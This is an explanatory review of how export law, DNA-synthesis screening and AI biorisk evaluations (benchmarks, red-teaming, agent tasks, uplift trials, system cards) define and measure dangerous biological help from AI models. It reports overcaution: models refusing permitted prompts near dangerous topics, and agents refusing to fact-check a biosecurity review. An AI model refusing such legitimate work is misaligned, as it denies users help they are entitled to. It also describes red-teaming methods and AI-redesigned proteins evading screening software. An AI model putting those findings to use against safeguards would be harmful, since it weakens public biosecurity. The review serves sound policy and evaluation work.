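| US select agent list | Possession, use and transfer of certain agents and toxins inside the US | To prevent theft, misuse and accidental release |

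An exporter can usually apply for a licence to ship a listed item, so listing an item does not ban its export. The select agent list, by contrast, applies even to laboratories that never export anything. They must register with the government, have their staff pass background checks, and report any theft, loss or release.

### Export law also covers information

The EAR control "technology" as well as objects. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the term includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. One example is proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus or the toxin ricin. ITAR has an equivalent term, "technical data", for information about military items. An AI model's answer could therefore fall under export law even if no one has handled a pathogen.

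The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) come closest in existing law to defining an undesired output. Under these rules, an answer is controlled if it concerns a listed agent, someone would need it to develop, produce or use that agent, and no exclusion applies.

The exclusions let scientists teach and publish without asking permission. The EAR do not cover "published" information, which is generally available to the public. They also exclude "fundamental research", whose results scientists normally publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. ITAR has similar exclusions for information in the "public domain" and for general scientific principles, and the EU regulation excludes public information and basic research.

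A developer's confidential test results would generally not qualify for the exemption for published information. Export law can therefore still apply to a dangerous answer that an evaluator keeps secret, as biosecurity requires. It may also apply to the output of a model trained only on public data. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model can combine public facts in ways that go beyond any single source, and that the result may count as new controlled information.

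The exclusions are a useful starting point for evaluators because they explain why a model should be allowed to repeat a textbook. But a model can provide uplift even when the information is public, since a chatbot that explained a published method could make a novice much more capable while revealing little or nothing that export law controls.

### The case for lists

Lists are precise, so two evaluators who disagree about what counts as a "significant" consequence can still agree on whether a particular bacterium is listed. Pannu and colleagues oppose using lists to test AI models, but they accept that lists set clear boundaries that make a policy easy to follow. They also think lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms, through export controls or law enforcement.

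Lists also have legal weight. Agencies have spent decades deciding licence applications under them, companies have built compliance systems around them, and violators can face civil and criminal penalties. A developer that adopted the same names would not have to persuade a regulator that its choices were reasonable.

Countries' control lists already share much of their content. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, keeps a database that combines the Australia Group, EAR, select agent and EU lists. The combined list has 39 groups of related pathogens, plus toxins, according to *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators in different countries could use it without first negotiating a definition.

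Control lists also fill a gap in the 2026 US research policy, whose seven outcomes don't cover a novice who grows an existing pathogen without modifying it. The lists name many of the pathogens and toxins such a novice might choose, so they suit Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds better than they suit thresholds for new weapons.

Even a list that names organisms leaves some room for argument about what it covers. When Alexanian and colleagues compared four programs that check DNA orders, the programs gave different answers on whether Araraquara virus was high-risk because of its relationship to Andes virus. Most of the differences over viruses were about classification. The lists also differ between countries, and the researchers' group has made it a priority for 2026 to address cases where regulation differs even though the risk is the same.

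### The case against lists

The control lists include *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, but not its close relative *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which farmers use widely as a biopesticide. Much general knowledge about growing and handling one species applies to the other. A model that refused every question relevant to the anthrax bacterium would also refuse many questions that a pesticide maker needs answered. If it refused only when a user named the listed species, it would leave most of the shared knowledge available.

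The name is also a poor guide to the risk of individual genes. Alexanian and colleagues note that most genes in the anthrax bacterium have little or nothing to do with what makes it dangerous. The gene for one of its toxin components is high-risk, but its ribosomal RNA genes, of a kind that every cell uses to make proteins, are not. A benchmark that counted every answer about the species as hazardous would include much ordinary biology.

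Lists also miss agents that nobody has added yet. Export controls cover some engineered organisms because they extend to certain genes from listed agents, even in another organism. But an altered version of an unlisted virus would usually fall outside them, however dangerous the change. Pannu and colleagues add that biotechnology increasingly uses parts of organisms to give other organisms new traits, which makes the identity of the whole organism less informative. They quote an earlier judgement that pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses.

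Some future products may not fit any of the categories. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, discusses engineered systems that range from biochemical assemblies that cannot reproduce to entities with a genome. It may be unclear how rules based on organisms or sequences apply to these systems. Tucholski argues for oversight based on a system's properties, its intended use and the setting of that use.

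Pannu and colleagues also worry that a list can make its users feel safer than they are, so that they stop watching for new dangers. Officials can update a list after a new pathogen is discovered, but a pre-release evaluation is supposed to anticipate what people might do with a model.

The disagreement is partly about what the rule has to control. When a customs officer has to decide whether a vial may leave the country, the name of its contents is a good basis for the decision. A model's danger lies in what it can help people do, often with many different organisms, rather than in any fixed contents. Evaluators could reasonably use lists to choose known agents for their tests, and use capabilities of concern to look for dangers that have no name yet.

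### The five test cases under the lists

The answers below assume a developer in the United States. They are interpretations of how the rules would apply, and no agency has ruled on them.

| Test case | EAR | ITAR | Select agent list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | No, because the facts are published | No, for the same reason | No |
| Routine procedure | Rarely, because such procedures are usually published | No, unless it involves unpublished information about a military agent | Only the laboratory work, if it uses a listed agent |
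| Immune escape | No, because the virus is unlisted | Only if the aim is a military agent | No |
| Toxin | Yes, if the toxin is listed and the information is unpublished | Only if the toxin is a military agent | The toxin itself, if it is listed and the laboratory holds more than a set amount |
| Laboratory error | No | No | Yes, if the pathogen is listed |

Export law can cover unpublished help with a listed toxin but not the prediction about the virus's immune escape, although Pannu and colleagues give the immune escape case higher priority.

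The select agent rules cover laboratory errors better than any developer's threshold does, because a laboratory must report the release of a listed pathogen whether a technician, a machine or a thief caused it. This duty does not apply to unlisted pathogens.

One part of the EAR depends on knowledge and purpose as well as on lists. US persons may not, without authorisation, provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development or production of biological weapons anywhere. This could cover help with a routine procedure if the provider knew the user was building a weapon. Developers seldom know that about an anonymous user, so the rule offers little guidance on what a model should answer.

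### DNA screening: from names towards functions

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a similar problem to AI evaluators, because most orders are harmless but a few could contribute to a weapon. A supplier uses software to screen each order for a "sequence of concern". If the software flags an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want it before deciding whether to fill the order and whether to report it, because a flag alone does not show that the customer is dangerous.

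US guidance has moved partway from defining sequences of concern by the name of the organism to defining them by function. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The 2023 guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) starts by including sequences whose best match is a regulated agent, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. Under that exception, a harmless gene that the anthrax bacterium shares with its unlisted relatives is not a sequence of concern.

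The same guidance recommends that suppliers also start flagging, as soon as practical, sequences known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity, even if they come from an unregulated source. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a summary from the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, presents this as an expansion of the earlier recommendations. A 2024 White House framework would have applied the broader definition from 13 October 2026.

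On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the policy's list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA). The policy will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance only once it is fully in force, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the research training provider CITI Program. NTI expects that to happen in October 2027.

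The policy applies only to buyers who receive federal money for life-science research. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026), says Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time. Without that money, the official definition of a sequence of concern could arrive late.

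### Making a functional definition usable

Deciding which sequences "contribute to pathogenicity" is difficult. According to the law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), an ISO standard defines a sequence of concern as a sequence at least 50 base pairs long that either "encodes for biological functions" or directly confers or increases toxicity or pathogenicity. The first criterion, read literally, would include almost any gene. The standard still refers to the Australia Group and select agent lists for its sample risk ranking.

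*ADAPT* (2026), a proposal for detecting AI-enabled pathogens, argues that governments cannot enforce rules that go beyond named organisms until they have an unambiguous, workable definition. Meanwhile, suppliers have to interpret vague guidance. Too many false alarms cost them money, and missed threats put the public at risk.

Alexanian and colleagues describe the most developed attempt to solve this problem. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which includes DNA suppliers, software developers and scientists, collected about 1.1 million sequences from listed agents, their unlisted relatives and common laboratory organisms. Four screening programs then classified each one:

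- They agreed on whether to flag 80.5% of all the sequences.
- They agreed on only 52.8% of the sequences from listed agents, mainly because many genes in bacteria and fungi are too poorly understood to judge.
- They directly contradicted each other on 4.4% of all the sequences.

Agreement does not prove that the programs were right, so the consortium also wrote rules for classifying sequences. Members propose changes, cite scientific evidence and discuss objections until no significant technical concern remains. In one case, the programs disagreed about whether a gene in a listed bacterium helped it cause disease. The consortium decided that the gene should not be flagged, and the developers updated their software. The new rules reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% among listed viruses and by 10.7% across the whole collection.

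The first version covers viruses that could cause human pandemics, listed toxins and several kinds of low-risk gene. In 2026 the consortium plans to work on the full range of listed bacteria and fungi, and on dangerous pathogens that no list includes. So the functional definition is still based on the lists, although it no longer treats every gene from a listed agent alike.

NIST has tested screening software too. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025), Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues report that every program detected more than 95% of the sequences that NIST considered concerning. Some of the remaining disagreements came from different definitions, and others from how the programs worked.

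AI evaluators could copy the consortium's method. Several organisations could classify the same set of model answers, find where they disagree, and write rules for those cases. The consortium also restricts access to its test sequences but describes its process and results publicly. The screening software is directly useful only for models that produce sequences, not for evaluating a chatbot's advice about a failed experiment. Alexanian and colleagues nevertheless think that biosecurity checks should extend to biological design software, chatbots and AI agents.

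### What AI-redesigned proteins showed

Most screening software checks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. This works well when similar sequences have similar effects and dissimilar sequences have different effects. AI protein design weakens the second assumption, because a model can generate a very different sequence for a protein with nearly the same shape.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a computer-based test of the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The researchers used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through the software, which missed thousands of the redesigned versions. They then worked with the software's developers on updates that detected many more of them.

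The result showed a weakness in the screening software, but it did not show that anyone could make a working weapon this way, because a protein with the right predicted shape may not function in a laboratory. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later laboratory study with harmless stand-in proteins. The study suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it enough to escape the updated software.

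Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues also tested whether the updated programs could recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four did so reliably with pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length in the new US policy. The other two did worse, but their upgraded versions did better. Detection still declined as the redesigned sequences became less similar to the originals. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and want software that predicts what a sequence does.

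No such software is ready for suppliers to use. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes starting with toxins, because their functions are easier to predict than the many interacting traits that make a pathogen dangerous. Pannu and colleagues would leave toxins until later when testing AI models. Both orders make sense, since researchers are more likely to solve the problem for toxins, but pathogens could do more damage.

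The *Science* study also shows that a definition can quickly become outdated. Similarity to a listed agent was a fairly good sign of danger until AI tools could change a protein's sequence while preserving its function. An AI benchmark that identifies danger by matching names or known sequences could fail in the same way.

### Sharing a test result with a foreign colleague

Export law can also obstruct the evaluations. Suppose a US citizen in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model, and it gives a detailed, unpublished answer about how to produce a listed toxin. The evaluator shows the answer to a Canadian colleague at the next desk.

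Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The evaluator has therefore exported the answer to Canada, although it never left the room. (The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents of the United States.) What happens next depends on the information and on the colleague's nationality:

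- For a toxin under the EAR, the evaluator may not need a licence, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group and the EAR allow many transfers of biological technology to its members.
- If the colleague came from a country outside the group, the evaluator would probably need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An exception exists for some work with foreign governments on biodefence, but it does not cover commercial use.
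- If the answer were about an agent modified for military purposes, ITAR would apply. The evaluator would then need authorisation from the State Department even for a Canadian, because ITAR's exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia leave out information about biological agents.

A first authorisation from either department can take a month or more, which is longer than SecureBio's whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both departments can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. These would help an established team but not one that needs a new specialist at short notice.

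One evaluation may involve many such transfers. A foreign expert might write the prompts, read the answers, review the report and help the developer fix the safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that a company under pressure to release a model will either test less or restrict the work to US citizens, which would exclude many of the best specialists.

Export licensing is probably a narrower problem than it first appears. Bloomfield and colleagues mention experts from Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU, which are all in the Australia Group, and much of the information under the EAR could therefore reach them without a licence. ITAR poses the greater difficulty. It covers fewer agents but may apply when evaluators test whether a model can help turn a pathogen into a weapon, and they cannot easily leave out such tests if they want to cover every step from design to release.

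An evaluator who persuades a model to describe steps towards a weapon might also worry about having "assisted" in its design, which US persons are forbidden to do. Bloomfield and colleagues think the law should not treat a good-faith test as assistance, but they wrote in December 2025 that without explicit guidance from BIS, the possibility of criminal charges could discourage legitimate research.

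Export law also gives developers a reason to test what their models will reveal. If a public model gave controlled information to a foreign user, that could be an export for which the developer was responsible. Removing the controls altogether would weaken the incentive to test, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose changes only for evaluations.

### Proposed guidance and safe harbours

The first proposal is for BIS and the State Department to issue guidance under the existing rules. The guidance would explain which licences evaluators should use, set guaranteed response times for their applications, and confirm that a genuine biosecurity evaluation does not count as helping to develop a weapon.

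The second is a safe harbour, a conditional exception that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The exception might cover only people from low-risk countries, and the organisations might have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. Bloomfield and colleagues would extend this approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which developers usually run at the same time.

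OpenAI asked for something similar in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025. It listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and requested general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. OpenAI has a commercial interest in faster testing, but the legal problem follows from the wording of the rules.

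Guidance would be quicker to introduce because the agencies could issue it without changing their regulations. It would settle the worry about prosecution, but many transfers under ITAR would still need a licence. A safe harbour would remove more of the delay, but officials would first have to decide what counts as a genuine biosecurity evaluation. If they accepted any test a developer described as one, companies could use the exception to share controlled information for other purposes. A strict list of approved tests would be easier to enforce, but it could exclude the new methods that evaluators need as models change.

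## Measuring undesired outputs and dangerous abilities

Research policies and control lists name dangerous outcomes and agents, but evaluators still have to design tests for them. A test can measure what a model says, what it is able to do, or what people achieve with it. The results can differ widely because a model may know a procedure but refuse to explain it, or explain it well to someone who then fails in the laboratory.

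### What each kind of test assumes

An undesired output is a response that a developer or a rule says a model should not give, so testers must know what is forbidden before they can count such outputs. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the permitted prompts overcautious models refused were usually close to dangerous areas of knowledge. SecureBio thinks a better definition of where those areas begin would reduce the errors. Until there is one, a model can lose marks because its developer and the tester drew the boundary in different places. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes encountering refusals as a user. Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research, and nearly every model refused at some point.

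Testers measure a model's ability with tasks chosen to represent the danger, so if the definition of biological risk leaves out toxins, the tests leave out work on toxins too. Researchers who measure what people achieve with a model must decide who the users are, which tools the comparison group gets and what counts as success.

Tests of a model's outputs and trials with people could give opposite results in the first two test cases. A chatbot that repeats textbook facts about a listed pathogen would score points on a test of hazardous knowledge, but a trial would probably show no uplift, because the comparison group could look up the same facts. When a model helps with a routine laboratory procedure, no single answer looks dangerous, but the people who received the help might get much further than those who did not.

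### Question sets

A benchmark is a set of questions given in the same form to every model. Experts write the questions, other experts may take the test to provide a baseline, and a program usually marks the answers. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI notes that readers can easily compare benchmark scores between companies and over time, which they cannot do with other tests.

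SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory work with viruses. Many questions include an image, and many depend on tacit knowledge. The question writers aimed for practical questions whose answers could not be found on the internet. As a baseline, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. SecureBio recommends requiring the test-taker to select every correct statement, which is harder for models than writing a free answer. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of the experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

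GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on a test of practical virology, nearly three times the expert average, but this does not mean it is three times as good a virologist. A high score shows that a model can solve written problems that most specialists get wrong, but not that a novice would notice such a problem, describe it properly or carry out the solution.

Other question sets are further from laboratory work. The biosecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Epoch AI compares many of them to a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions for AI research assistants, the model has to find errors that were deliberately added to published procedures, but an attacker could read the correct versions instead.

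The Biothreat Benchmark is instead built around the tasks an attacker would carry out. In the first part of *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's score on a long list of unrelated questions can hide a danger. The 25% of questions that a model answers correctly might together give fairly complete instructions for one task, even though failing the other 75% makes the model look weak. They therefore divide an attack into broad categories of activity, the categories into elements, and the elements into tasks. For each task, they write the queries an attacker might have, and then the exact prompts to give a model. Testers can add up the results at any level to see where the model helps most.

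The scheme separates attackers by skill, since a state programme and a small extremist group would ask a model different questions. It also covers tasks outside biology, such as choosing a target and keeping a plan secret. It includes the decision whether to attempt an attack, because access to a model could make an attacker more confident. These choices define the threat, but the pilot version covers only bacteria, so a model's help with a virus would not affect its score.

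The researchers make the comparison with existing tools when they choose the prompts, by looking for ones that ordinary search tools cannot answer. In the third part of the series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried 1,010 prompts on an open-source model, which they did not name because it refused so few of them. They kept refusals low because the pilot was meant to study the quality of the answers. After removing the refusals (about 8%) and some nonsensical answers, including some that mistook the bacterium brucella for Brussels sprouts, they had 942 answers to score.

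Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations each scored between 200 and 400 answers. They rated accuracy, completeness and safety from 0 to 10, and novelty from 0 to 5. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely an ordinary user would be to accept the answer and stop looking. This estimate is useful because a convincing wrong answer may hinder an attacker. But the experts were guessing how users would behave, and no user tried to act on the answers.

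Many benchmarks use safer stand-ins for the agents on control lists. Ackerman and colleagues think this can mislead, because models learn from what people have published. Less information is usually public about laboratory work with a controlled pathogen than with a common one, but more may be public about the controlled pathogen's history as a weapon. A model's ability with the stand-in may therefore differ from its ability with the real agent. Their benchmark names real agents but includes no correct answers, which lowers the risk that the test will spread dangerous information.

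### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, experts act as attackers. They pick a goal, question the model over a long conversation, follow up on vague answers and judge whether the whole exchange would have helped a real attacker. These conversations can reveal dangers that no single question would, such as a series of harmless answers that together form a plan. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists expert red-teaming for two levels of danger, alongside question sets, virology tasks and trials with people.

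Experts score the model by judgement, usually using their own knowledge of what an attacker could find elsewhere as the baseline. The results are hard to repeat because two experts may ask the same model different questions and judge its answers differently. Experts also ask better questions than novices and notice bad answers, so their sessions can overstate how much the model would help a novice.

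Testing can also miss harmful uses. Ackerman and colleagues point out that testers need to be at least as good as attackers at finding these uses, yet as far as they know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. Red-teamers have the same limitation. Readers can rarely judge how serious it is because, as Epoch AI found, companies often don't report who did the red-teaming or how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities.

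### Agent tasks

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, and scores what it produces. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compares models with human experts on tasks that need both biological and software skills. Leading models match or exceed the experts. The scores exclude refusals, so they measure ability rather than willingness to help. The researchers also checked one result in a real laboratory, where an older OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a robot successfully join pieces of DNA.

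Agents do worse when they must decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. The agent receives everything the laboratory knew at a certain point and has to choose the next experiment. Biologists checked the tasks, and each answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

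Each agent tried each task only once, and the 95% intervals for the two highest-scoring agents run from the low thirties to the high forties. The marking may also penalise sensible choices that differ from the laboratory's. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it. An expert could supply such a hint but a novice usually could not, so the same agent might help them to very different degrees.

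Results from *ABC-Bench* alone would suggest that agents work at expert level, while results from LabBench alone would suggest that they still need an expert beside them. Both conclusions could be right for the tasks tested. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because older benchmarks often use tidy images chosen for scientific papers. None of the three benchmarks shows whether a person could turn an agent's work into a finished organism.

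### Trials on a computer

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the model, so a large enough trial can separate the model's effect from differences between participants. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, but also the slowest and most expensive.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which novices solved biosecurity-relevant problems on a computer. Novices with access to models did better than those with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. Chan and colleagues report that the trial covered eight sets of tasks and that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

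The 4.16 multiple makes the change in ability sound larger than it was. According to the newsletter article *Novice Uplift?*, average accuracy was about 5% without a model and 17% with one, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded averages differ by a factor of about 3.4, so 4.16 was presumably not a simple ratio of the two.) An attacker who can check answers and try again might still benefit a great deal from the improvement. The trial could not test whether these novices could have done the physical work.

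### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how LLM assistance affects novices' physical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers registered their main question and methods in advance. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

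The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates. Half studied biological sciences, 32% studied other scientific or technical subjects, and 18% came from the humanities or elsewhere. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

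The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The internet group could read websites and forums and watch videos, but software blocked AI tools. Nobody could ask another person for help.

Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and a list of materials, many of them irrelevant. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

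The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the model group did better. The ranges are 95% intervals, which give the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Model group | Internet group | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
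| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Core tasks, estimated from all five tasks together | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | – |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated the same way | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | – |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the model group if models made no difference. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, and the P value for the main result is far above that. However, the model group succeeded more often in four of the five separate tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

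### Why the result does not prove the absence of uplift

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The marginal risk formula multiplies everything else by the chance of success, so these two effects would lead to opposite decisions about safeguards.

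The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on such rare successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

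The last two rows of the table combine all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses more of the data. They suggest a modest benefit, with about an 86% probability that AI models help at all with a typical task. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes both no effect and a negative effect. The significant result for regular attenders is also weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions and is one of many comparisons.

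The trial gives better evidence against a very large effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws the same conclusion, and Hong and colleagues think their estimate makes an improvement of more than 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely. That limit applies only to novices working for eight weeks in a laboratory already set up and supplied, and only to the models of mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the trial's last few weeks. OpenAI alone has released several stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate even for 2025.

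In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the trial's results before they were known. They forecast success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models, far above the actual rate in either group. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had rated the evidence on laboratory success as low when estimating the risk of bioterrorism, and the forecasting errors support that rating.

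### Did hands or advice hold the novices back?

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on skills that text cannot teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

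The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 33 people used a correct combination in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

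So the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. The people who chose correctly may have been more able, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice. Still, a large share of the failures began with a decision made on a computer, the kind of work where models have improved most. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though none of these participants used a 2026 model.

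Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that people overestimate how much the need for hand skills protects against misuse. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial supports the first part of their argument, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard. It gives less support to the rest, because so few people in either group managed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

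Brent and McKelvey make a similar argument using the historical example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One success in chemistry is weak evidence of how often people would succeed in biology, but it does show that a motivated person can get further than a paid volunteer might.

### What system cards conclude

Developers combine these tests into a judgement and publish it in a system card. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave serious help to people with basic training, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A developer that must rule out danger can draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence as a researcher who must demonstrate uplift. For example, the laboratory trial did not demonstrate uplift, but it could not have ruled it out.

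By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, which is its CB-1 threshold. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic considered the help that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave to unskilled people limited, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with expertise.

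Mythos 5.1 received the same two verdicts, and Anthropic again held them "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's outside review of that decision describes a mix of automated tests and tests run by people. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced alongside Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Anthropic was thus judging its later, stronger models partly with tests built for weaker ones.

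SecureBio found no distinct step change in ability with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This result is hard to interpret on its own because, when earlier models have already passed the expert baseline, a small increase may mean that ability has levelled off or that the test can no longer measure the improvement.

### Saturated tests and real-world risk

A benchmark is saturated when models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that most public biological benchmarks were saturated, including LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It thought the Virology Capabilities Test was more informative because its questions are difficult and draw on practical experience. Even so, it thought that a high score on any of these benchmarks doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous, though a low score probably means the model adds little risk.

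Tests that companies keep private are even harder to assess. In its trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the performance of people using the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Epoch AI could not tell from the system card whether such a score was possible. Secrecy may protect dangerous details, but publishing a test's scoring range would not reveal any.

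Epoch AI also noted that none of the tests properly measured hands-on skills or how an attacker would get access to a laboratory. It still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. It suggested regular laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, but warned that they could overstate the risk by supplying a laboratory that real attackers would have to find for themselves, or understate it by ending after a few weeks, when a determined attacker would keep going.

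In the 2026 review, Turner also asks how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The two trials published in February 2026 illustrate the gap. One found a large gain on computer-based tasks, and the other found a small, uncertain gain in laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory with evidence. Because the trials used different tasks and participants, the difference between their results is not a precise measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate.

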